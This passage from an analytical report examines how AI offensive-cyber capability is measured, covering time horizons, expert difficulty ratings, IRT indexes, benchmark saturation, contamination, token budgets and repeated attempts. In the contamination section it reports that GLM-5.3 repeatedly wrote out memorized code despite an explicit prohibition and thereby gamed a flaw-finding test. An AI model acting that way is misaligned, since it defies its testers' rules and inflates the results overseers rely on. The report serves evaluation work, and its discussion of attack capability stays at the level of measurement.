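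The best models of mid-2025 had a 50% horizon of six minutes, about a tenth of what METR had found for software tasks. Peters suggested that attacks might be harder for models because a single wrong step can ruin a chain of actions and the system gives little feedback. The human times were probably also too short. Cybench's times are those of the fastest teams, and Peters used them as a guide when he estimated times for the other puzzles. If every time in the data were a third of what a typical expert needs, the horizon would be 18 minutes rather than six.

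Each model had one attempt per task, and OpenAI's o4-mini did slightly better than the larger o3. Peters attributed this to chance and to the shortage of long tasks. Two-thirds of the 552 tasks were terminal commands that take a person four minutes at most. Peters (2025) noted in a follow-up, *extending cyber task horizons*, that all the longer tasks were capture-the-flag puzzles.

According to Peters's *3 months career transition into ai safety research software engineering*, the work led to the founding of Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit. Its 2026 study addressed several of these weaknesses. Lyptus Research advertised paid work for security professionals, with tasks matched to their skills (*Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons*), and ten took part. The study drew on seven benchmarks, the original five plus CVE-Bench and CyberGym, so it also included flaws in real software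 (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 452*). The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the study used 291 tasks and gave models two million tokens for the main result. The best two models, both from February 2026, had 50% horizons of 3.1 hours (GPT-5.3 Codex) and 3.2 hours (Claude Opus 4.6).

That is about 30 times the figure Peters found for models released eight months earlier. Growth at the rate he estimated, a doubling every five months, would explain only a threefold rise. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from the new tasks, better human times and looser limits on the models, so the two results are a poor basis for estimating a trend.

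UK AISI's suite of narrow tasks requires a model to find and exploit weaknesses in self-contained systems. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. The longest task takes 12 hours. AISI also grades the tasks by the skill they require, from "technical non-expert" (such as a data analyst) to "expert".

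UK AISI reports 80% horizons, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 16 minutes, much shorter than Lyptus's three hours. Part of the gap comes from the different success rates. On the example curve with a β of 0.8, the 50% horizon is 3.3 times the 80% horizon, so 16 minutes at 80% would correspond to about 53 minutes at 50%. Differences in the models, tasks or human times could explain the rest.

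### Ratings by experts

Timing people is impractical for a full attack, which can take an expert weeks or months. Irregular instead asks specialists to rate difficulty against written criteria. Its SOLVE framework rates tasks in vulnerability discovery and exploit development, and *Introducing SOLVE+* extends this to whole scenarios. Under SOLVE+, the people who design a test rate it before any AI model attempts it.

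The designers divide the scenario into steps and rate each step on five capabilities: vulnerability research, exploit development, reconnaissance, social engineering and operational security (avoiding detection). A sixth capability, planning, gets one rating for the whole scenario. The six capabilities are divided into 21 parts, each with a table of descriptions to guide the rating. For example, a step's rating for breadth of reconnaissance is 0 if the task already names the target, 3 if the solver has to combine a few related sources, and 10 if the target actively hides. Each capability's rating is a combination of its parts' ratings, using fixed weights. Colleagues review the ratings before Irregular uses the test.

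The rule for combining capabilities is very different from an ordinary average. If c₁ to c₅ are the five ratings for a step, its score is:

ln(exp(c₁) + exp(c₂) + … + exp(c₅) − 4)

A step's score depends mostly on its hardest component. A step with ratings of 3.0 for exploit development and 1.9 for operational security scores 3.2, and a step with two ratings of 3.0 scores 3.7. An easy component can't lower the score, although it would lower an average. Irregular combines the step scores into a scenario score with the same kind of formula, then adds a fifth of the planning rating.

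| Score | Who could usually solve it |
|---|---|
| 0.0–3.9 | A newcomer to security research |
| 4.0–6.9 | An experienced researcher |
| 7.0–8.9 | An expert |
| 9.0–10.0 | A researcher with top skills |

As an example, Irregular rated a public ten-step exercise based on the methods of APT29, a Russian espionage group. The two hardest steps scored 3.4 and 3.0, so every step was within a newcomer's reach. The whole scenario scored 5.4, in the range for an experienced researcher. Planning accounted for 0.84 of that, and most of the rise above 3.4 came from adding up the steps.

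The total is therefore sensitive to how finely the designers divide a scenario. Ten steps rated 3.0 add up to 5.3 before planning. If a designer splits one of these steps into two equal halves, the total stays the same only if each half is rated about 2.4, which the formula doesn't guarantee. To limit this, Irregular recommends that each step centre on one main capability. It also calls the total coarse, because scenarios with very different demands can have the same score. It publishes the scores for each step alongside the total.

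SOLVE and SOLVE+ rate the difficulty of tests, so measuring a model also requires its success rate at each difficulty level. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports these rates for tasks built with SOLVE. Leading models scored near zero on the hard tasks until mid-2025 and roughly 60% by late autumn. The tasks stayed the same, but both the models and their scaffolds changed, so the rise isn't due to the models alone.

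Irregular suggests that a rating can also show how much a model adds to its user's skill. A model that completes a step rated at expert level lets a newcomer perform that step as an expert would. This added skill is closer to what a government wants to know than the percentage of tasks solved, but measuring it depends on judgements that Irregular describes as subjective. Having two teams rate the same scenario independently would show how reliable those judgements are.

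### Whether long tasks are hard for models

Both approaches assume that what is difficult for people is difficult for models. AISI acknowledges exceptions, in which models struggle with tasks that people finish quickly, or easily complete tasks that people find hard. A few exceptions would only add noise to a time-horizon estimate, but if they were common, human time would be the wrong scale.

Researchers can check this by estimating each task's difficulty from the models' results alone, using IRT, and comparing it with the human time. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) did this for 170 of METR's tasks and found that the logarithm of human time and the estimated difficulty shared 81% of their variation. It used this relation to predict human times for Cybench from the models' results. For 92.3% of the tasks, the prediction was between half and twice the time of the first team to solve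 the task, but the predicted and actual times shared only 45% of their variation.

The Cybench result is more relevant to cyber but hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues left out tasks that no model had solved, which were probably among the longest. Removing them narrows the range of times, which lowers the shared variation even if the underlying relation is just as strong. The competition times are also a noisy measure of human effort. The weaker fit could therefore reflect poor human data as much as a real difference between people and models.

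Even when human time predicts difficulty well overall, it can predict very little over part of the range. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that, between 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that took people longer were hardly any harder for the models. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Peters's six-minute result falls in the 2-to-30-minute range, so if cyber tasks follow the same pattern, a small gain in ability there would have produced a large gain in the horizon.

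Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect a steady relation between human time and AI success beyond METR's longest tasks, which take people about 30 hours. They also cite earlier studies of video understanding and of a broad range of office work, in which human time predicted success poorly. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from mathematical puzzles. It treats a horizon as a summary of one benchmark, and the horizon's length as dependent on the people timed and the kind of task. On this view, Opus 4.6's horizon of 3.2 hours applies to Lyptus's tasks, and a different set of three-hour attacks could be much harder or easier for it.

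### Few timings for the longest tasks

Human times are least reliable for long tasks, which matter most for measuring current models. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken by experts who complete it, so if three experts take 1, 2 and 8 hours, the length is 2.5 hours. If the slowest expert gives up instead, the length drops to 1.4 hours, although the task is no easier. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that METR acknowledges this downward bias.

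*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* gives a more extreme example, in which one task takes anywhere from 1 to 10 hours and another takes anywhere from 1 to 100. If experts stop after 10 hours, the times for successful attempts will look about the same for both tasks. Horizons based on such times would be too short, because the longest tasks take people longer than the recorded times.

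UK AISI's suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and few experts have completed them under timed conditions. Solving five of the six gives a model a success rate of 83%, while solving four gives it 67%, so a single task can move a model across the 80% line at that length. Shorter tasks make the fitted curve more stable, but the estimate for long tasks then depends more on the curve's assumed shape. The strongest recent models solve nearly all six, which makes their time horizons even less certain.

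Running the same tasks more often does little to improve the estimate. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of the sets of repeated attempts in METR's data, the model either solved the task every time or failed every time. If the attempts had been independent, the figure would have been about 60%. A better estimate requires more long tasks, and timing four experts on one eight-hour task takes up to 32 hours of skilled work.

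Even so, AISI considers human baselines a more objective measure of difficulty than the alternatives. A new model release can change the difficulty that IRT assigns to a task but doesn't change a human timing, even if that timing is wrong.

### A unit that people understand

The main argument for human time is that its meaning doesn't depend on the benchmark data. Peters argues that a policymaker can understand that a model has a 50% chance of completing an attack task that takes a person six minutes, and can ask what would follow if six minutes became a day. Liu and colleagues point out that IRT scores have no such meaning until someone ties them to something like human time.

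| | Time horizon | SOLVE+ | IRT score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of difficulty | Experts' working time | Experts' ratings | Models' results |
| Data needed | Human times and a model's result on each task | Ratings and a model's result on each step | Overlapping results from many models |
| Meaning of a value | Length of task at a stated success rate | Skill a person would need | Position relative to other models |
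| Main weakness | Few timings for long tasks | Raters' discretion | Value depends on the models and tests included |

Because task difficulty is based on human times rather than model results, a tester can calculate a horizon for a single model, while IRT needs results from many. But the tester needs results and human times for each task, so most of the published totals behind the Cyber ECI can't be used. Neither a horizon nor a single IRT score shows whether a model is better at web attacks or at network intrusion, but SOLVE+'s scores for each step do show those differences.

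Human times may do more to make a ranking of models readable than to improve the ranking itself. Nguyen and Fithian rescaled the abilities from their own IRT model to match METR's scale and got almost exactly METR's published horizons, with 99.6% of the variation in common. On those tasks, METR's horizon is close to an IRT score expressed in human working time. In cyber, the two approaches also give similar estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones. According to Clark, Lyptus estimated that the open-weight model GLM-5 was 5.7 months behind the leading closed models. The Cyber ECI later gave a gap of 6–7 months for newer models.

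BRIDGE converts IRT difficulties into human time, with each extra unit of difficulty multiplying the time by about 2.26. This method could produce a horizon from tests on which nobody has timed an expert, such as ExploitBench. But BRIDGE fits the conversion to METR's general software tasks and tests it on only one set of security tasks, Cybench, where it explained less than half of the variation. A cyber horizon calculated this way would be in hours, like one based on timed experts, but there would be much weaker evidence that those hours match the time people actually take.

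## Benchmarks near their ceiling

A time horizon or a fitted score can place a model precisely only if the model fails some of the tasks. On a saturated benchmark, top models solve almost all the solvable tasks. The highest attainable score is often below 100%, because some tasks have faulty descriptions and others are impossible. Epoch AI explains that even a model with perfect skills either cannot score higher than this or needs luck to do so.

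### Maximum scores below 100%

Epoch AI corrects two components of the Cyber ECI for this. On CyberGym, it found that about 5% of the 1,507 flaws have descriptions too vague to identify the flaw, so it treats 95% as the maximum and divides every score by 0.95. It suspects the true maximum is lower still, because the instructions don't make clear that only the described flaw counts. A model may crash the program through a different flaw, and the attempt fails because that flaw also crashes the repaired version. Anthropic reports that leading models cause a crash of some kind at least 95% of the time, so many of their failures on CyberGym may come from unclear instructions.

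The correction for ExploitGym is much larger. Its 898 flaws include some that nobody can turn into code execution, because its developers didn't filter them out. They told Epoch AI privately that 60–70% of the flaws probably allow code execution with the standard defences off. Epoch AI therefore sets the maximum at 65%, or about 584 flaws, which raises Mythos Preview's score from 17% to 27%. ExploitBench needs no correction, because its 41 flaws are known or strongly suspected to allow code execution and GPT-6 Astra has scored 100%.

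The choice of maximum matters because IRT converts a score p into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), to estimate ability. A rise from 0.50 to 0.52 adds 0.08 to the log-odds, but a rise from 0.95 to 0.97 adds 0.53. A small error in a score near the maximum therefore causes a large difference in estimated ability. A score of 0.62 has log-odds of 0.49 if the maximum is 1, but 3.03 if the maximum is 0.65. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21, that difference equals about 12 index points, more than half the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

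In June 2026, Epoch AI reported that its results were not sensitive to the maximum score assumed for ExploitGym, as long as it was at least 50%. The best model then scored far below any plausible maximum. Scores are now much higher. OpenAI reports 42.4% for GPT-6 Astra, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) gives 48.5% for GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security work. The table shows how the assumed maximum changes two leads, measured in log-odds.

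| Assumed maximum | Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Cyber's lead over GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| 65% | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| 50% | 0.39 | 1.76 |

Mythos Preview's lead hardly changes, which fits Epoch AI's finding. GPT-6 Cyber's lead is seven times as large with a maximum of 50% as with no correction. A maximum that low is unlikely, but even within the team's range of 60–70%, the lead falls from 0.56 at 60% to 0.38 at 70%. These figures assume that OpenAI kept the benchmark's default defences and marking rules. If it did, an index that includes the newest models needs a better estimate of the maximum than the one that was good enough in June. That would require checking which of the unsolved flaws are exploitable.

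### The effect on each kind of index

Including saturated tests in an average shrinks the differences between the best models. Suppose an index weights four tests equally. One model scores 0.97 on each of three saturated tests and 0.60 on a new one, while another scores 0.95 and 0.30 respectively on the same tests. The first model leads by 0.30 on the only test that can separate them, but by only 0.09 on the index. Future progress will also look slow, because even a perfect model could beat the leader's average by only 0.12.

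In an IRT fit, a score near the maximum gives little more than a lower bound on the model's ability. For example, if a benchmark has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, and scores are accurate to within 2 percentage points, a score of 50% places ability between −0.08 and 0.08. A score of 97% places it between 2.9 and 4.6, and a score of 100% shows only that it is above 3.9.

The Cyber ECI's squared-error fit gives scores near the ceiling very little weight. If two benchmarks have equal slopes, a score of 50% on one counts about 74 times as much as a score of 97% on the other. This protects the index if the model also has scores on harder tests. If it has none, the fit can still produce a value, but that value will depend heavily on noise and on the fit's penalty for large values.

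The protection fails if the analyst doesn't notice that the maximum is below 100%. If a benchmark's true maximum is 65%, a model that solves nearly every solvable task might score 62%. That looks like a middling score, so it gets a lot of weight in the fit and counts as evidence of moderate ability. A flatter estimated slope for the benchmark can partly compensate, but the S-shaped curve will still rise towards 100% after the real scores have stopped rising.

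If a model solves the longest tasks in a suite, the suite can't set an upper bound on the model's time horizon. In AISI's suite, Mythos Preview solved all six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more in every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth after AISI removed its token cap. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, so the tests provide almost no information about where the models would start to fail.

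On the example curve from the previous section, with a β of 0.8, a model that solves 95% of 12-hour tasks has an 80% horizon of about 46 hours. If it solves 99% of them, the horizon is about 194 hours. The extra 4 percentage points quadruple the horizon, and six tasks are far too few to measure such a difference. The steepness of the curve, β, is also unknown at these lengths. If β were 1.6, the horizon for a model that solves 95% of the tasks would be about 24 hours instead of 46.

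Saturation explains part of the dispute over Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. People first compared the two models on nearly saturated tests, where they looked about equal. With ExploitBench and ExploitGym included in the index, GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead of the trend (90% interval: 1 to 5 months), and Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead.

The two models also differed on AISI's cyber ranges. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. That gap is weak evidence by itself, since two equally good models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. It is stronger evidence when combined with the results on Cooling Tower, which only Mythos Preview had completed.

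### Answers seen in training

A model can also reach the top of a benchmark partly from memory, if it saw the tasks or their solutions in training. This contamination is especially likely for benchmarks built from old flaws, because the fixes are public and often the exploits are too. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* points out that these tasks still involve real work, such as adapting an exploit to a particular system. But they can't show whether a model would have found the flaw before anyone disclosed it.

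OpenAI checked for contamination by building a second version of ExploitBench from 20 serious flaws in the same JavaScript engine, all from June to August 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the original and 39.0% on the new version, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% and 5.5%.

Memory probably doesn't account for the whole drop. OpenAI notes that some of the new flaws may not allow code execution, so the highest attainable score may again be below 100%. The newer flaws may also be harder to exploit. Sol's result partly reflects a 300-round limit, and Sol scored 11.5% when it hit fewer limits. Still, the 39% is the better measure of what Astra can do with a recent flaw in this engine.

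CyberGym's contamination check found no significant effect, but it covered only four models from 2025, and newer models may have memorized more. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes a test in which Irregular inserted new flaws into open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. A model that has memorized the original code can look for what has changed. A review of the records found that memorized code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs examined.

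That figure is not the share of successes that depended on memory, because the remembered code gave GLM-5.3 an early clue in some runs but only supported a finding the model had already made in others. But the result shows that planting fresh flaws in old code doesn't remove contamination. Cutting off internet access doesn't either. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly wrote out remembered code even though Irregular had prohibited it. Irregular has also seen closed models use remembered code.

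An IRT index has difficulty handling contamination because it fits a single difficulty to each benchmark for all models. Suppose a model could solve 40% of the tasks unaided and has memorized the answers to a third of the rest. Its score rises to 60%, which adds 0.81 to its log-odds, and the fit attributes the increase to ability. The tasks are no easier for models trained before the answers were public, so the benchmark exaggerates progress between older and newer models.

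### FrontierCyber

Irregular designed FrontierCyber to avoid saturation and known solutions. Axios reports that it was released in late June 2026. The targets are real products, including current phones, routers and databases, with their normal defences wherever the test set-up supports them. Irregular does not plant flaws or tell the model where to look. Each challenge specifies a target, a goal (such as reading a protected file) and a starting position, and the model proves success by retrieving a hidden string. Some challenges use old software versions with known flaws. Irregular labels these challenges separately because they test exploit development rather than the discovery of flaws.

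The designers don't know the solutions, so they have to predict how difficult each challenge is. They consider factors such as how complex the system is, how closely experts have examined it, and how many steps an attack would probably need. They sort the challenges into four difficulty bands, then check these predictions against what models achieve. They also place markers in the systems to detect partial progress. For example, Irregular installs an app with a unique name on a phone. If a model with access only to the browser mentions that name, it has probably got past a protection.

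Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. The success rates by band were:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The benchmark separates these two models well and has plenty of room above them. The difficulty predictions look less successful, because Sol did about equally well on easy, medium and hard challenges, and Astra did better on the hard ones than on the medium ones. Chance may explain some of this, but until the difficulty bands match the results better, "solves 39% of hard challenges" is a poor description of Astra's level. The total score is more reliable because errors in predicted difficulty don't affect it.

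The attainable maximum of FrontierCyber is also unknown. A target without a planted flaw may have no flaw that is usable from the given starting position. The zeros in the elite band could mean that the challenges are beyond current models or that some of them are impossible. ExploitGym has the same problem, but its team could estimate how many of the flaws were exploitable.

The design also doesn't rule out every kind of outside help. In one challenge described in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Sol had to run code outside a restricted environment. It noticed a fix that the software's maintainers had added to the public code 55 minutes before the test began, worked out what it was for, and completed the challenge about four hours into the test. This is impressive and worrying because the fix didn't reach users for another four days. But Sol was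 exploiting a flaw that someone else had found, so the result doesn't show skill at discovering flaws.

### Linking new tests to old ones

Index makers have to keep adding harder tests, and the new scores mean little until they are on the same scale as the old ones. Averaging can't do this. OpenAI's published results show the effect of simply replacing one component. Suppose an index averages ExploitBench, ExploitGym and SRE-Bench, a newer test of reverse engineering (working out what compiled software does without its source code).

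| | Average with original ExploitBench | Average with June–August version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.9 | 30.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.8 | 56.5 |

Astra is more than 20 points ahead of Sol in both columns. On a chart that used the original version for Sol and the newer version for Astra, the lead would be less than 2 points. To avoid this, the index maker has to test the older models on the new component or start a new series.

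An IRT index links tests through models that took both, so the precision of the link depends on those models' scores. In the earlier example, the benchmark has a difficulty of 0, a slope of 1 and scores accurate to within 2 percentage points. If the only linking model scores 97% on it and 50% on the new test, the new test's difficulty could be anywhere from about 2.9 to 4.6. A weaker model that scores 80% on the old test and 15% on the new one would narrow that range to less than 0.6. The best links therefore come from models that score neither near the maximum on the old test nor near zero on the new one. This is a good reason to run last year's models on this year's tests, although developers are usually more interested in their latest model.

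Saturated tests are still worth keeping in a fitted index. Irregular notes that they can compare smaller models, detect a loss of capability, and confirm that a model has reached a certain level. In an IRT fit, they help place older and weaker models on the scale with little loss of accuracy in the top scores. An average keeps them at full weight, so dropping them makes more sense there.

FrontierCyber's difficulty changes even if Irregular leaves the challenges alone, because companies fix their products and secret flaws become public. Irregular therefore publishes results for dated versions, called snapshots, and warns that a June run and a September run are not comparable even on the same snapshot. In its first published evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges (9.6%). The score in the later evaluation was 34 of 226 (15.0%). The larger set, the passage of time or a different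 scaffold could have raised the score, and the published totals don't show which did.

An index that includes both evaluations would have to treat them as separate components, as Epoch AI does with OpenAI's old and new capture-the-flag tests. Sol was tested on both, so its scores can link them. Its log-odds were −2.24 in the first evaluation and −1.73 in the second, which suggests that the second was easier by 0.51. Subtracting 0.51 from the log-odds of Astra's 38% score on the second gives an expected score of about 27% on the first. This calculation assumes equal slopes and depends on a single model, so an error in either of Sol's scores would carry over to the estimate for Astra.

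This is also why past index values change. If results from the next models tested on both versions suggest that the newer one is harder than Sol's results implied, the index value of every model with a score on it rises. Such a revision corrects the scale and shouldn't be counted as an improvement in the models.

Saturated tests make poor links partly because repeated runs give different scores. In Irregular's Atomic suite of 22 short tasks, Sol's average success in simulated network attacks was 98% in the first report and 94% in the second. In log-odds, this is a drop of 1.14, about as large as a fall from 76% to 50%. The suite's ranking of models also depends on the measure used. Sol solved all 22 tasks at least once in the first report. The newer Astra solved only 20, but it had the higher average in all three of the suite's categories.

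### How long the new tests last

The newest tests differ greatly in how much room they have left:

| Test | Leading published result | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber | 38%, GPT-6 Astra | 15% |
| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 | 39.0%, GPT-6 Astra | 5.5% |
| ExploitGym | 48.5%, GPT-6 Cyber | 30.3% |
| CyScenarioBench (multi-stage attacks) | 59%, GPT-6 Astra | 27% |
| SRE-Bench | 88.0%, GPT-6 Astra | 55.9% |
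| Zero Energy (cyber range) | 100%, GPT-6.2 Astra | 0% |

A new benchmark can already be close to saturation. Astra solved 99.2% of the tasks in SRE-Bench within four attempts, although OpenAI chose the benchmark partly because it was novel. In Epoch AI's June list, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0% on CyScenarioBench and Mythos 5 scored 36.7%. Astra has since solved 9 of the 10 scenarios at least once. On ExploitGym, a score of 48.5% is already about three-quarters of Epoch AI's estimated maximum, which leaves less room for improvement than if the maximum were 100%.

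Zero Energy, one of several harder successors AISI built to The Last Ones, reached its ceiling on first use. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, it has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route to the target. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months on it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts, GPT-6 Astra solved it in every run it completed, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

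An error in the router's settings made the range easier than AISI had intended, because models could reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). The range also had no human or AI defenders, only automated protection. But Sol failed under the same conditions in which both Astra models succeeded, so the result is still good evidence of a large improvement from Sol to the Astra models.

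Zero Energy would add little to an index. Sol scored 0% and both Astra models scored 100%, so an IRT fit could only place the range's difficulty somewhere between Sol's ability and theirs, and it couldn't separate the two Astra models. Counting completed steps, as AISI does on The Last Ones, is also harder when the range has no planned route. The Astra models did differ in time and cost, with GPT-6.2 Astra's median run taking 15.4 hours and costing $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

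## Token budgets, repeated attempts and scaffolds

The two Astra models tied on Zero Energy partly because AISI let the runs continue for so long. A 24-hour limit, which is between their median completion times, would probably have given GPT-6.2 Astra a clear lead. GPT-6.2 Astra would still have completed at least half of its runs, while GPT-6 Astra would have failed at least half.

Every cyber score depends on the conditions of the test. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) treats a success rate as a function of the model, the procedure for running it, the tasks, the information the model sees, the environment, the scaffold and the budget. A measured rate is an estimate for that combination "rather than an intrinsic property of the model". Composite indexes usually list scores by model alone, so interpreting them requires knowing how much the other conditions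 can change the scores.

### More tokens, higher scores

Until late 2025, extra budget rarely affected a cyber result, because most models stopped making progress early. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes how this changed. AISI and Irregular each ran some of their private tasks with unusually large budgets, 50 million tokens per attempt at AISI and 1,000 rounds at Irregular. Both condensed the record of earlier work so a model could keep going within its fixed memory. Recent models benefited from 10 to 50 times the typical budget, while older models gained less.

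In AISI's results, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, which is roughly 5.4 points for each of about 4.6 doublings. At that rate, another 25 points would require another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens. AISI cautions that its samples were too small to estimate exact success rates and that it couldn't fully separate the effect of the model from that of the scaffold. But the models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as unsolved.

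AISI plots the average number of steps completed on the cyber range The Last Ones against tokens used, up to 100 million. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, and its average was still rising at the 100 million token limit. The curves are least certain at their upper ends. For three older models, AISI has 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only five up to 100 million.

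*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* measures the slope at the end of each of these curves, and counts a curve as nearly flat if the score is rising by less than 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still above that rate at 100 million tokens. The other two had nearly flat curves. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five, seems to have reached the limit of its ability, and a newer version of Mythos Preview levelled off at a high but incomplete score. On 71 capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. So for most of these models, the published score is a lower bound that depends on when AISI stopped the test.

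Lyptus Research found an even larger effect on the time horizon. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's 50% horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when Lyptus increased its token budget from two million to ten million. Lyptus estimated that the horizon has doubled every 5.7 months for models since 2024. At that rate, a gain of this size would take about ten months.

Some of the gain may have come from a second attempt rather than a larger budget. An unsigned summary of the study, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, describes the larger-budget run as a repeat of the tasks that the model had failed. If so, the model kept any lucky successes from the first run and got another try at every task it had failed. On the example horizon curve with a β of 0.8, a second independent try would raise the 50% horizon by a factor of about 2.1 with no increase in the budget, compared with the factor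 of 3.4 that Lyptus measured. The second try probably contributed a factor of less than 2.1, because Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's data that repeated attempts at a task usually end the same way.

Some models gain almost nothing from extra tokens. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports on a joint testing exercise in which one unnamed model reached its token limit on about 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed, but a much larger budget barely raised its success rate. Another model reached a limit of 2.5 million tokens on only 19% of its failures. Reaching the limit on a failed task doesn't show that the limit caused the failure, so testers have to rerun the tasks with a higher limit to find out.

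Limits on the number of rounds can also affect the gap between models. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* compares a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with another OpenAI model on a test of exploit development. Sol outperformed the other model with the standard 300 rounds, partly because it needed fewer tokens per solution, but its lead was smaller with 600 rounds.

Results at large budgets matter for security because attackers can buy tokens too. *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Heelan, 2026) describes agents that built more than 40 distinct exploits across six scenarios. Heelan predicts that the number of tokens a group can process over time will soon limit its attacks more than the number of hackers it employs. His experiment was small, but if he is right, a score from a test with a tight token cap will be a poor measure of what a well-funded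 attacker can do.

### Why AISI keeps a low cap

Despite its own findings, AISI gives models only 2.5 million tokens per task in the narrow suite it uses to estimate time horizons. A constant cap keeps new results comparable with old ones. Without the cap, the newest models would also solve so many of the tasks that AISI couldn't calculate a horizon. AISI acknowledges that the cap and its simple scaffold understate what models can do.

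If the cap lowered every model's score equally, it would do no harm to comparisons. But AISI finds that recent models benefit most from higher limits. Suppose an older model gains 2 percentage points with each doubling of tokens and a newer one gains 6:

| Tokens per task | Older model | Newer model | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 30% | 35% | 5 points |
| 10 million | 34% | 47% | 13 points |
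| 50 million | 39% | 61% | 22 points |

A trend based on the first row would miss most of the progress between the two models.

The cap could also exaggerate progress. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* found that newer models could solve more of the capture-the-flag tasks and used fewer tokens on those they could solve. If a model needs 2 million tokens for a task that took its predecessor 4 million, the newer model may succeed under the cap where the older one failed, although both would solve the task with a larger budget. But the cap probably understates progress more than it exaggerates it, because the newly solvable tasks were mostly hard ones, which tend to need more tokens.

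### Several tries at the same task

A tester can also spend extra tokens on more attempts. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. When p is 0.2, this chance is 0.83 with 8 attempts and 0.93 with 12.

Tasks in a benchmark differ in difficulty, so *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) averages this formula over all of them to get pass@k. The result depends on how a model's successes are spread across the tasks. Suppose two models each have a pass@1 of 20%. The first solves every task 20% of the time, so its pass@12 is 93%. The second solves a quarter of the tasks 80% of the time and never solves the rest, so its pass@12 is 25%. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that, over many attempts, how fast pass@k grows depends on how many tasks the model has a very small chance of solving.

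The definition of one attempt also varies between evaluations. In the non-cyber tests in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, an agent could submit up to 999 answers in a single run. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, the extra submissions raised the average score by 10.4 percentage points over the first answer alone. Pass@1 is therefore a much more lenient measure when a run allows repeated submissions than when it accepts a single answer.

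The same source compared one long run with ten short runs that each had a tenth of the tokens. On TerminalBench, the long run succeeded 65.7% of the time on average, while at least one of the ten short runs succeeded 72.0% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6, however, did better with the long run. Fixing the total token budget therefore doesn't settle how models compare, because the best way to divide it differs between models.

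### Mixed rules in the Cyber ECI

The Cyber ECI combines components scored under several of these rules. The table uses Epoch AI's descriptions from June 2026 and the earlier count of 34 separate tests.

| Scoring rule | Components | Number of tests |
|---|---|---|
| Average of single attempts | UK AISI's puzzles and ranges, CTI-REALM, CVE-Bench, Cybench, CyberGym, CyScenarioBench, ExploitBench, ExploitGym | 13 |
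| Pass@8 | SCONE-Bench | 1 |
| Pass@12 | OpenAI's capture-the-flag tests, old and new set-up | 2 |
| Pass@16 | OpenAI's cyber ranges | 15 |
| Not stated | InterCode-CTF, NL2Bash, XBOW's web test | 3 |

More than half of the tests count a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. On each OpenAI range, a model that succeeds once in 16 attempts gets the same score as a model that succeeds every time.

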